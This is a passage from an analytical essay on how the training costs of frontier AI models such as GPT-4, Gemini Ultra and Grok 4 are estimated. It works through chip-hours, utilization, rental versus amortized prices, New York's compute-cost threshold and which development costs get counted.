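The published figures of $40 million, $63 million, $78 million, $79 million and $90 million for GPT-4 are below $100 million, while Altman's "more than $100 million", the half-billion estimate and the $800 million purchase cost are above it. Only the $63 million, $78 million and $79 million figures are based on rental rates for the final run, as the legal definitions require. By those figures, GPT-4 would not have met the $100 million threshold.

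GPT-4 would have missed the $100 million threshold only narrowly, since its 57 million chip-hours would cost about that much at $1.75 each. Neither text specifies the length of the rental contract, and cloud providers charge more for shorter commitments than for a three-year one. A developer that averaged in those higher prices could have reached a different answer from one that used the three-year rate, and both could have called their assessment reasonable.

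The choice would have made no difference for GPT-4, because it was also below the compute threshold. Even at the A100's peak speed, 57 million chip-hours amount to 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The law firm Foley (2024) wrote in July that no existing model reached 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest run, Gemini Ultra's, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

The two tests also diverge as computation gets cheaper. On A100s at $1.37 an hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations cost about $305 million, so any model that met the compute test would also have met the dollar test. On H100s at an illustrative $2 an hour and the same utilization, they cost about $140 million. If the price of computation kept falling by 28% a year, that cost would drop below $100 million in about another year. After that, the dollar test would exempt some models that the compute test was meant to cover.

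New York has since dropped the dollar test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals and replaces the original article. A frontier model is now any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

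The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's later law uses the same revenue test.

The compute-cost definition had almost no time to apply. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was March 19, 2026, counting from the signing date. Eight days later, the governor signed the amendment, which moved the start to January 1, 2027. From that date, the law contains no training-cost threshold.

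## How many chip-hours the run used

The 57 million chip-hours used above for GPT-4 is the midpoint of a range. A run on 25,000 A100s takes 54 million chip-hours if it lasts 90 days and 60 million if it lasts 100 days.

### GPT-4

Patel and Wong also gave a figure for GPT-4's training compute, about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and put its utilization at 32% to 36%. With the A100's peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, that is enough to calculate the chip-hours the other way:

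> at 36%: 2.15 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.36 × 3,600) ≈ 53 million
>
> at 32%: 2.15 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.32 × 3,600) ≈ 60 million

The two ranges are almost the same, but the second does not confirm the first, because Patel and Wong may well have calculated the utilization from the other numbers in their account. If they did, the match was guaranteed, as it was for iGPT-L.

The compute figure has a similar problem. Patel and Wong describe a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly 280 billion of them active for each token. They say OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeated text. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.18 × 10²⁵, which agrees with the compute figure, but every input comes from the same article.

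This consistency is still some evidence for the figures, because unrelated guesses about the model's size and the hardware could easily have implied a utilization of 5% or 150%. The implied utilization was near the bottom of the normal range for large runs. But analysts can also use the formulas to fill in a missing number, and an outsider can't tell which numbers somebody leaked and which the analysts derived.

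The article's cost estimate doesn't quite fit its own hardware figures. At about $1 per chip-hour, $63 million buys 63 million chip-hours, enough to run 25,000 chips for 105 days. That is 5% longer than the 100 days at the top of the article's range, and the difference may be due to rounding.

Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimates very likely rely on the same leak. Its database table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and Epoch AI says it calculated the compute from the hardware and the training duration. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) uses a duration of 90 to 100 days from the same database. Both the chip count and the duration are the same as the leaked figures. In the database notes, Epoch AI also cites SemiAnalysis as a source for the amount of training text and says OpenAI has not verified it.

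The notes give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's compute, or about 0.4 to 2.1 times the estimate. This interval is far narrower than the factor of 31 that the entry's "Speculative" grade allows.

SemiAnalysis later published a different chip count. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, repeat the compute of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90 to 100 days, but with about 20,000 A100s. They put the cluster's combined peak speed at 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is what 20,000 A100s would reach, so the new number isn't a typing error. Fewer chips doing the same work in the same time must have had a higher utilization:

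> over 100 days: 2.15 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6.28 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 40%
>
> over 90 days: 2.15 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6.28 × 10¹⁸ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 44%

With 20,000 chips, the run uses 43 to 48 million chip-hours, a fifth less than before. At the same prices, the rental cost falls from $78 million to about $62 million, the amortized cost from $40 million to about $32 million, and the purchase cost from $770 million to about $610 million.

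The older count fits better with SemiAnalysis's other reporting. In 2023, Patel and Wong called GPT-4's utilization "extremely low" and blamed an "absurd number of failures". A year later, Patel and Nishball reported that AI labs training trillion-parameter models on H100s were reaching up to 40% utilization in the 16-bit format. For the 20,000 count to be right, OpenAI would have had to match or beat that in 2022, on older chips and in a cluster that kept failing. The counts could both be true if the cluster had 25,000 chips but typically only about 20,000 were training the model at a time. A customer renting the whole cluster would still pay for all 25,000.

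### The effect of utilization

Utilization affects a cost estimate only if the estimator starts from FLOP instead of chips and days. Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, because the hardware method requires an assumption about utilization. Cost estimates should start from chips and days to avoid the same assumption.

The table starts from GPT-4's compute and uses the $1.37 rental price and the $0.69 amortized cost per chip-hour from the previous section.

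| Utilization | Chip-hours | A100s needed for 95 days | Rental cost | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64 million | 28,000 | $87M | $44M |
| 34% | 56 million | 25,000 | $77M | $39M |
| 40% | 48 million | 21,000 | $66M | $33M |
| 50% | 38 million | 17,000 | $52M | $26M |

The cost differs by a factor of about 1.7 between the two ends of the usual 30–50% range, which is more than the spread between the published rental estimates for GPT-4.

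Much of the lost time goes to coordinating the chips. GPT-4 was too big for one chip. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI split each layer across the eight chips of a server and divided the layers into 15 groups, so one copy of the model took up 120 chips. Each batch of text passes through the groups in order, so the last group is idle at the start of the batch and the first is idle at the end. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. Patel and Wong thought 15 groups were too many for efficient training and suspected that OpenAI needed them because memory was limited. Even with 15 groups, each chip had to hold about 30 GB of parameters, and many of the chips may have had only 40 GB of memory.

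The cluster also trained many copies of the model at once on different text, and the copies had to combine their adjustments over the network. Patel and Wong suspected that the cluster was several smaller clusters joined by links about a quarter as fast as those inside each one, so every chip would have had to wait for the slowest connection.

Hardware failures also waste time, and they become more frequent as clusters grow. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives the example of a chip that fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. In a cluster of 100,000 such chips, one fails every 30 minutes. At the same rate, a cluster of 25,000 would have a failure every two hours, or more than 1,100 during a 95-day run.

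Developers limit the work lost to failures by saving the model's state at intervals, known as checkpointing, and restarting from the last save. Patel and Nishball work through an example with 100,000 chips, two seconds per training step and a save every 100 steps. A failure just before a save destroys 99 steps of work, or about 5,500 chip-hours (229 chip-days), and the average loss would be half that. If a failure occurs every 30 minutes, the cluster uses 50,000 chip-hours between failures and loses roughly 5% of them to repeated work, not counting restart time.

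Saving more often reduces that loss, but the cluster has to pause for each save. According to Patel and Nishball, most leading labs have a faster method, in which a spare server copies the current state from the memory of a working one. In their example, this cuts the loss to about four chip-days. A single broken chip also takes its whole eight-chip server out of the run, and repairs may take hours or days.

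Tests run under good conditions can overstate the utilization of a real training run. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 3 405B in the 16-bit format on Nvidia's own H100 cluster reached about 54% utilization with anywhere from 576 to 2,304 chips. When Meta trained the real model on about 16,000 H100s, it got 41%, and 38% in a later stage with much longer texts. Using the benchmark value to estimate Meta's chip-hours would have made the estimate about a quarter too low.

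Some of that difference may come from newer software. In the same article, utilization for a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, with no change in hardware. A utilization figure therefore depends on when it was measured and on the number format, as well as on the chip. The Llama test ran about 1.6 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, but its utilization was only 43% because the H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

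The Information reported a far lower value in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. According to a person who had seen an internal memo, utilization at xAI, which had about 500,000 GPUs, had been around 11% in recent weeks. A company-wide average is a poor guide to a single large run, because demand for GPUs comes in bursts as researchers stop to study their results before starting the next job. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%. For a large run whose developer hasn't published a value, 30–40% is a safer assumption than the 54% from the benchmark.

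### Gemini Ultra

No leak about Gemini Ultra is as detailed as the one about GPT-4. Google's Gemini Team described the hardware as "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators across multiple data centers". *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 chips and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and according to the notes, the compute figure combines benchmark scores with "guesstimates about the hardware setup".

In the benchmark method, Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated on each curve and takes the median. To test the method, the researchers left out some models with known compute and estimated it. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate was 4.6 times the true compute for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3 405B.

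The method infers more compute from higher scores, so it overestimates how much compute well-designed models used and underestimates how much inefficient ones used. Patel and Nishball believe that Gemini Ultra used at least roughly as much compute as GPT-4 but had an inferior design. If they are right, the method underestimates the compute used to train Gemini Ultra.

The estimate's chip count and utilization are also uncertain. The 57,000 chips correspond to 14 of Google's standard groups of 4,096, a number that traces back to SemiAnalysis. Journalists have reported that Google gathered 77,000 chips for Gemini. Epoch AI reportedly assumed 40% to 60% utilization, which is high compared with the measured values above, and calculated a total of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

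The assumed duration has an even larger effect. A comment in Epoch AI's notebook reportedly gives it as three to six months, but the code beneath uses one to six. Changing the code to match the comment would raise the hardware estimate to about 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the two is presumably a mistake, and Google has published nothing that shows which.

Epoch AI's overall estimate for Gemini Ultra has also changed, from reportedly 8 or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024 to 5 × 10²⁵ now. Patel and Nishball's June 2024 chart shows roughly 7 × 10²⁵. Before the model's release, SemiAnalysis expected Google to pass GPT-4's training compute "by 5x" within the year, which would have meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

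The next table shows how these figures would change the cost. It is based on the TPU v4's peak speed of 275 teraFLOP/s, a utilization of 40%, and the assumption that the published costs of $191 million and $30 million correspond to the current compute figure.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Days on 57,000 chips | Rental cost | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 million | 92 | $191M | $30M |
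| 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 177 million | 129 | $267M | $42M |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 227 million | 166 | $344M | $54M |

If the published costs were calculated from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, recalculating them with the present figure would lower them to about $106 million and $17 million. The AI Index's estimate hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so either Epoch AI had already lowered the compute figure when the first cost came out, or nobody recalculated the cost afterwards. The first seems more likely, since Foley was already quoting 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024.

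All three durations in the table are plausible for a run of this size, so the chip count can't rule out any of the compute figures. The revision alone changes the compute figure by a factor of 1.8, a larger effect than moving utilization from 30% to 50%. It could also reverse a ranking, because at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Gemini Ultra would have a higher amortized cost than GPT-4.

### Falling disclosure

Estimates for newer models rest on even less information. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that level but had no confirmed training details. They asked developers to report their compute. Since then, the leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing training times and parameter counts for their largest models.

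By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but it gave no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It inferred only that the eight were probably above the threshold, based on their abilities and their developers' hardware. Benchmark scores don't help with reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because these models do extra computing while they answer a question, and a high score may reflect that computing instead of training.

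Some of the remaining compute estimates are based on cost. Epoch AI took the known training cost of Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, and divided it by a cloud provider's price. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from comments by Anthropic that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and got a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting these compute figures back into dollars recovers the developer's own statement, with some extra error from the assumed price and utilization.

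For xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The inputs are of very uneven quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis; Epoch AI assumes the 700-watt version |
| Chip-hours | 246 million | details of Grok 3's training, scaled up by an assumed amount |
| Training compute | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | largely xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague" |
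| Rental price | $1.90–$2.20 per chip-hour | assumed 90% interval |
| Electricity | 310 GWh | calculated from the chip-hours |

Epoch AI calculated the cost twice, once from rental prices and once from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. As with GPT-4, the matching results don't show that the number of chip-hours is correct.

The estimate for Grok 4 builds on the one for Grok 3, which depends partly on GPT-4. In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the training time on 100,000 H100s and from xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. For GPT-4's compute, Epoch AI uses 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimated cost of a model released in 2025 therefore still depends partly on a number that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. xAI has reportedly also said ten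 times rather than 15, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's compute and chip-hours for Grok 4 imply a surprisingly high utilization:

> 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 3,600 × 246 million) ≈ 57%

That is well above the 41% utilization Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B, and also above the benchmark on Nvidia's own cluster. If xAI trained in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is higher, the same numbers would imply about 29% utilization, which is plausible. If it trained in a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at $2 each. The chip-hours could also be right and the compute figure too high. The published inputs don't show which explanation is correct.

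It is also unclear which stages of training to count. xAI's launch presentation seemed to indicate that Grok 4 used equal amounts of computing for initial training and for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its successes. If so, a strict definition of the final training run would exclude perhaps half of the computing.

A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive known run at roughly ten times GPT-4's in 2023 dollars. Ten times $40 million is $400 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 after adjusting for inflation. But the chart doesn't name the model, and its data come from Epoch AI's database, so it is not an independent estimate.

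In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. By then, the largest data center in Epoch's records, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It could supply Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about 15 days. Larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4, but outsiders have had too little information to estimate their size.

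## What each chip-hour cost

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's researchers probably assumed nearly the same number of chip-hours for GPT-4, so their estimates differ mainly in the price of each hour. The hourly price also accounts for the sixfold gap between the rental and amortized costs of Gemini Ultra.

### A100 prices

Patel and Wong assumed that OpenAI paid "about $1" per A100-hour, while the AI Index's $78 million estimate implies $1.37. Over 57 million chip-hours, that difference comes to $21 million, but the two estimates differ by only $15 million. The extra $6 million arises because Patel and Wong's inputs give only $54 million to $60 million at exactly $1, less than their estimate of $63 million. If they were rounding down from $1.10, the difference in price accounts for the whole gap.

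SemiAnalysis had used $1 per chip-hour for OpenAI before. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT reportedly cost over $600,000 daily to run* (2023) reports the firm's estimate that running ChatGPT cost $694,444 a day on 28,936 GPUs, or $1.00 per chip-hour. The figure therefore looks like the firm's standing assumption about OpenAI's costs rather than a leaked price.

The same firm had also published higher prices. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, January 2023) reported a baseline of about $1.50 per A100-hour for clusters of 256 chips, based on surveys of startups and larger companies. It gave Microsoft's list price on a three-year contract as $1.36. OpenAI used about 100 times as many chips and rented them from Microsoft, which was also its investor, so a price a third below the baseline is plausible.

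A rent of $1 might not have covered Microsoft's costs, though. If the A100s were new in 2022, depreciation under the formula plus electricity comes to about $1.00 per chip-hour, which leaves nothing for buildings, staff or profit. If the chips lost value as slowly as used prices suggest, the cost was closer to $0.42 and Microsoft would have had a comfortable margin.

Customers who make no commitment pay far more. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing* (2026) listed the A100 at $3.67 an hour in June 2026. The A100 was Nvidia's best available data center chip when GPT-4's training began, so the price in 2022 was probably not much lower.

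| A100 price | Per chip-hour | GPT-4 at 57 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Wong's assumption for OpenAI | $1.00 | $57M |
| Microsoft's list price, three-year contract | $1.36 | $78M |
| Patel's baseline for 256-chip clusters | $1.50 | $86M |
| Google's list price without commitment, June 2026 | $3.67 | $209M |

The price in the last row, $3.67 an hour, is a poor guide to what any developer pays for a large run. Three months' rent at that rate would cover the lowest prices that dealers were asking for a used A100 in early 2026. But providers show this price most prominently on their websites, and an estimator who picks it will overstate the rental cost by a factor of about 2.7. The other three prices are within a factor of 1.5 of one another, so the price of an A100-hour is less uncertain than the number of hours.

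### How Epoch AI chose a price

Cottier and colleagues had a database of 90 rental prices, collected from 2015 to 2023 and covering about two dozen types of chip. They used the likely provider's price dated closest to when the developer had probably arranged the hardware. If the database had no suitable price, they used alternatives such as the price of a similar chip.

To estimate when a developer arranged its chips, the researchers counted back from the model's publication by the length of the training run plus two months. For GPT-4, published in March 2023, this gives October 2022, two months after training had finished. The error probably did not affect the cost estimate, because the researchers found that rental prices changed little over time, and their price data were so sparse that a date a few months earlier would often have led to the same entry.

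The contract length matters more. Patel thought most customers wouldn't want a three-year contract for a chip released in 2020, but the researchers used the three-year rate only as a stand-in for negotiated discounts.

The rule should therefore have produced Microsoft's three-year price, and the published figure suggests that it did:

> $78,352,034 ÷ $1.36 ≈ 57.6 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for 96 days

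The $78 million in the AI Index is thus probably a list price multiplied by the leaked chip count and a duration from the middle of the leaked range. That calculation can't match the figure exactly, because the researchers also adjust for inflation. They use a US producer price index for data processing and hosting, which is included in *training-cost-trends*, Epoch AI's published code and data for the paper. An index for one industry can rise more slowly than general prices, which may be why GPT-4's figure grew by less than 1% between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

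### Prices from another date

An estimator has to use prices from the time of the run. A later price gives the cost of repeating the run, which is usually much lower. Patel and Wong calculated both. In July 2023, they wrote that a developer could repeat GPT-4's initial training on about 8,192 H100s in about 55 days, at $2 per chip-hour:

> 8,192 × 55 × 24 × $2 ≈ $21.6 million

They rounded this to $21.5 million, about a third of their estimate for the original run. An hour on the newer chip cost twice as much, but its peak speed was 3.2 times as high, which by itself would have reduced $57 million to about $36 million. The rest of the saving comes from higher utilization. The H100s would need about 56% utilization to finish in 55 days, compared with the 32–36% that Patel and Wong reported for GPT-4. The 56% figure is slightly higher than the later benchmark on Nvidia's own cluster and far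 higher than the 41% Meta achieved on a real run. At 40%, the repeat would take 15 million chip-hours and cost $30 million.

The repeat could still have been feasible at the lower price if the developer had trained in an 8-bit format, because the same pace is only 28% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed.

Google's chips also became more expensive per hour but cheaper per unit of computing. According to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022), an hour on a TPU v4 cost 61% more than an hour on the previous version but delivered 2.23 times the performance. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell by 28%. Someone comparing only the hourly prices would conclude that training had become more expensive.

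The difference grows with time. Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year. If rental prices fall at that rate, a run that cost $78 million in 2022 would cost about $19 million four years later. The lower figure is useful for estimating how many organizations could now train a model of GPT-4's size, but not for working out what OpenAI spent.

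### What a TPU cost Google

Anyone estimating GPT-4's training cost can look up what an A100 sold for. Google didn't sell the TPU v4, so the $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra depends on what Cottier and colleagues thought the chip had cost Google. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Google had begun selling TPUs to several outside companies, so later estimators may have real prices to work with.

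Cottier and colleagues made two estimates of the TPU v4's cost. For the low one, they started with the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's H100, which they put at $8,665 per chip, including its share of the server and network. They scaled that down to 28%, because the TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's peak speed, then raised the result by 48% because computing power was more expensive when the TPU v4 came out. This gave $3,570, or $2,203 for the chip alone.

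The high estimate, $12,119, is what Google might have charged for a TPU v4 if it had sold the chip in competition with Nvidia's. It is based on the prices of similar GPUs, adjusted for speed and date.

The researchers expected the true cost to lie between the two. The low figure omits Google's research and development, the higher cost per chip of smaller production runs, and the expense of designing the chips jointly with the chip company Broadcom. The high figure includes Nvidia's markup, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips. They took the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, which lies the same ratio from both:

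> √($2,203 × $12,119) ≈ $5,167

The paper gives $5,176, apparently with two digits swapped. The error makes no difference, but either end of the range is about a factor of 2.3 away.

Some evidence suggests a cost toward the low end. The Next Platform reports that Google uses manufacturing processes a generation or two behind the newest because a larger share of the chips then come out without defects. On the other hand, $12,119 may be too low as a market price, because it is based on peak speed, at which the TPU v4 is about 12% slower than the A100. Google reports that the TPU v4 was 40% faster on average in five tests from the industry benchmark MLPerf. A buyer who went by those results might have paid around $19,000 for one. That figure is a generous upper limit, because Google had an interest in the comparison and part of the advantage came from how well its systems scaled to many chips.

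### The sixfold gap for Gemini Ultra

Both published costs for Gemini Ultra can be rebuilt from inputs that Epoch AI has made public. *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 chips, and the 2025 AI Index, which takes its training durations from Epoch AI, puts the run at around 100 days. Together they give

> 57,000 × 100 × 24 ≈ 137 million chip-hours
>
> $191.4 million ÷ 137 million ≈ $1.40 per chip-hour

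The number of hours is slightly higher than the previous section's 126 million, which came from the compute estimate and an assumed utilization of 40%. The $1.40 rate is less than half of Google's list price for a TPU v4 without a commitment, which is $3.22 an hour. That suggests Epoch AI used a long-term rate here too. At the list price, the run would have cost $440 million.

The amortized cost starts with a $5,176 chip, which comes to about $10,400 with its share of the server and network. Under the depreciation formula, this hardware was worth about $5,300 per chip when training began, roughly two years after Google announced the TPU v4. The hardware for all 57,000 chips then lost about $27 million in value during the run. Cottier and colleagues put the cluster's maximum power at 35 megawatts and assume that TPUs draw 43% of their maximum on average. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, 100 days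 of electricity adds $3 million, which brings the total to the published $30 million.

Replacing $5,176 with the low and high estimates shows how much of the gap comes from doubt about the chip:

| Assumed cost of one TPU v4 | Amortized cost of the run | Rental cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $2,203 | $14M | 13 |
| $5,176 | $30M | 6.4 |
| $12,119 | $65M | 2.9 |

Renting costs 2.9 times as much as owning, even if Google's chips are valued at open-market prices. At $19,000 per chip, the amortized cost would be about $100 million, well below $191 million. Uncertainty about the TPU's cost can therefore explain a factor of 2.2 in the gap, and the choice between rental and ownership explains the remaining factor of 2.9.

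That 2.9 is higher than the ratio of 2 for GPT-4. Google charged about as much for an hour on a TPU v4 as Microsoft did for an hour on an A100, even though the TPU was slower on paper. The TPU had also lost half its value before the run began, according to the depreciation formula. List prices don't automatically fall as hardware ages, so the gap between rental and amortized cost tends to be wider for older chips.

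The rental price was also hypothetical at this scale. According to The Next Platform, Google had eight groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, about 33,000 in all, at its Oklahoma data center in October 2022. A customer who wanted 57,000 would have needed all of them and most of a second site of the same size.

### Which model cost more

Splitting each cost into hours and price shows why the two models change places:

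| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Ultra ÷ GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 57 million | 137 million | 2.4 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.37 | $1.40 | 1.0 |
| Amortized cost per chip-hour | $0.69 | $0.22 | 0.3 |
| Rental cost | $78M | $191M | 2.4 |
| Amortized cost | $40M | $30M | 0.75 |

At cloud prices, an hour on either chip costs about the same, so the model that used more chip-hours cost more. The cost per operation is also nearly the same for both models. Voronoi's *Google’s Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop* repeats the AI Index's figures of 21 billion petaFLOP for GPT-4 and 50 billion for Gemini Ultra. Dividing the rental costs by these figures gives $3.73 and $3.83 per 10¹⁸ operations, a 3% difference. Gemini Ultra's estimated training cost is therefore 2.4 times GPT-4's almost entirely because it is estimated to have used 2.4 times as much computing, and the cost comparison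 is only as reliable as those compute estimates.

On amortized cost, Google's cheaper chips slightly outweigh the extra hours, but that result depends on a guess at what each chip cost Google. If a TPU v4 cost more than about $7,100, Gemini Ultra was the more expensive model by this measure as well. If Cottier and colleagues had used the ordinary average of $2,203 and $12,119, which is $7,161, instead of the geometric mean, the two models would have tied at about $40 million.

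GPT-4's amortized cost is uncertain too. If Microsoft's A100s were new in 2022, it was about $57 million, and Gemini Ultra's was higher only if a TPU v4 cost more than $10,000.

Gemini Ultra probably used more computing than GPT-4, and Google probably paid less for each operation than the owner of GPT-4's hardware did. The second conclusion is fairly safe because, even at $12,119 per chip, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost per operation is about 30% below the one implied by the $40 million estimate for GPT-4. It remains unclear which training run cost more in total.

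Gemini Ultra may have cost Google more to train than the low amortized figure suggests, because Google rents TPUs to customers and couldn't rent out these chips while they were training its own model. If it could have rented out all of them at $1.40 per chip-hour, it gave up $191 million in revenue. That probably overstates the loss. Vaibhav Singh, a product manager for Google's TPU service, told The Next Platform that engineers often work with 64 chips or fewer, so Google might have needed nearly 900 such customers at once to occupy the whole fleet.

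## What is counted besides the final training run

On the same cost basis, the estimate for GPT-4 rises from $40 million to roughly $140 million or more when it covers the model's whole development instead of only the final training run. Most of that increase depends on guesses about experiments and about how staff spent their time.

### The layers of scope

A developer pays for experiments and failed runs long before the final run. Stanford HAI warns in the 2025 AI Index that the cost of these runs and of datasets adds up quickly, but its own figures exclude both.

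After the final run, staff fine-tune the model and evaluate its abilities and safety. Fortune (2023) reported at GPT-4's launch that OpenAI had spent six months fine-tuning it for safety and ease of use. That is longer than the final run, but the work probably used far fewer chips. If OpenAI had used 1,000 A100s (an invented number) for all six months, the total would be 4.4 million chip-hours, or $6 million at $1.37 per chip-hour.

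Staff costs are the pay of the researchers, engineers and managers who develop the model. The total depends heavily on whether it includes equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at AI labs.

Data costs include licenses for text and payments to people who write sample answers or rate the model's answers. Patel and Wong reported that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on millions of examples, some written internally and some from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. For illustration, two million examples at a hypothetical $5 each would cost $10 million. OpenAI probably paid little for the text used in the final run, since its licensing deal with the Associated Press came after GPT-4's training.

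Finally, someone has to pay for the data center building and the people who run it.

| Figure for GPT-4 | Final run | Experiments and failed runs | Fine-tuning and evaluation | R&D staff | Data | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Wong, $63M | yes | no | no | no | no | in the rental price |
| Stanford HAI, $79M | yes | no | no | no | no | in the rental price |
| Cottier and colleagues, $40M | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
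| Cottier and colleagues, $90M | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cottier and colleagues, full development | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Even the broadest estimate by Cottier and colleagues leaves out the costs of the data center, its staff and its maintenance. The two rental figures include a share of these costs, so an estimate for the final run alone can include costs that an estimate for the model's whole development omits.

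Patel and Wong gave $63 million as the cost of "this run alone" and wrote that the true cost was much higher, but they did not estimate how much higher.

### Experiments and failed runs

Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4's experiments. Cottier and colleagues therefore multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor estimated from other projects. They estimated a 90% probability that total development compute, including fine-tuning and evaluation, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

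OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, and BLOOM is an open multilingual model from BigScience, a research collaboration.

| Evidence | Total compute ÷ final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, counting only its smaller versions | 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure, one part experiments to two parts training | 1.5 |
| OPT-175B, from its developers' own cost estimate | about 2 |
| BLOOM, with 63% of compute going to smaller models | 2.7 |

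The first two values are probably too low. The GPT-3 figure leaves out failed runs and all other experiments, and Meta's "training" includes some retraining and adjustment of settings that would count as experiments here.

Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit at 4 because they thought it plausible that a developer would need several large experiments before the final run. They didn't take the figure from any project. They used a log-normal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios, so its median is the geometric mean of the two limits, √(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2.

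GPT-4's final run used up about $36.5 million of hardware value, and 2.2 times that is $80 million. The published hardware figure of $90 million is closer to 2.2 times the run's full $40 million cost, which includes electricity. This difference is small compared with the multiplier's range, which alone allows for anything from $44 million to $146 million.

### Staff pay

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for only four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra) because the method needs a list of contributors:

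> staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × annual pay × years of development

A contributor list doesn't record hours, so Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's 284 contributors had workloads of between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. The median gives the equivalent of 57 full-time people. The equivalent would be 14 people if everyone had worked at the lower limit, and 227 if everyone had worked at the upper limit.

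For pay, they averaged data from two websites that collect salary information, and from one of them they used only the figures for Google software engineers. They put base salaries at $140,000 to $160,000 and added 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits. Equity adds another $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The median total is $330,000, so GPT-4's staff would have cost

> 57 × $330,000 ≈ $19 million a year

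or about $38 million if development took two years. Cottier and colleagues warn that these pay figures may be especially unreliable for OpenAI in its earlier years, when its equity was hard to value.

When equity is included, staff costs make up 29% to 49% of the total development cost, depending on the model. Excluding equity lowers the top of the range to 33%, and the paper gives the bottom as 19% in one place and 21% in another. An estimate of how much cash a developer needed should exclude equity, because the company pays it in shares. Equity is still a cost to existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink.

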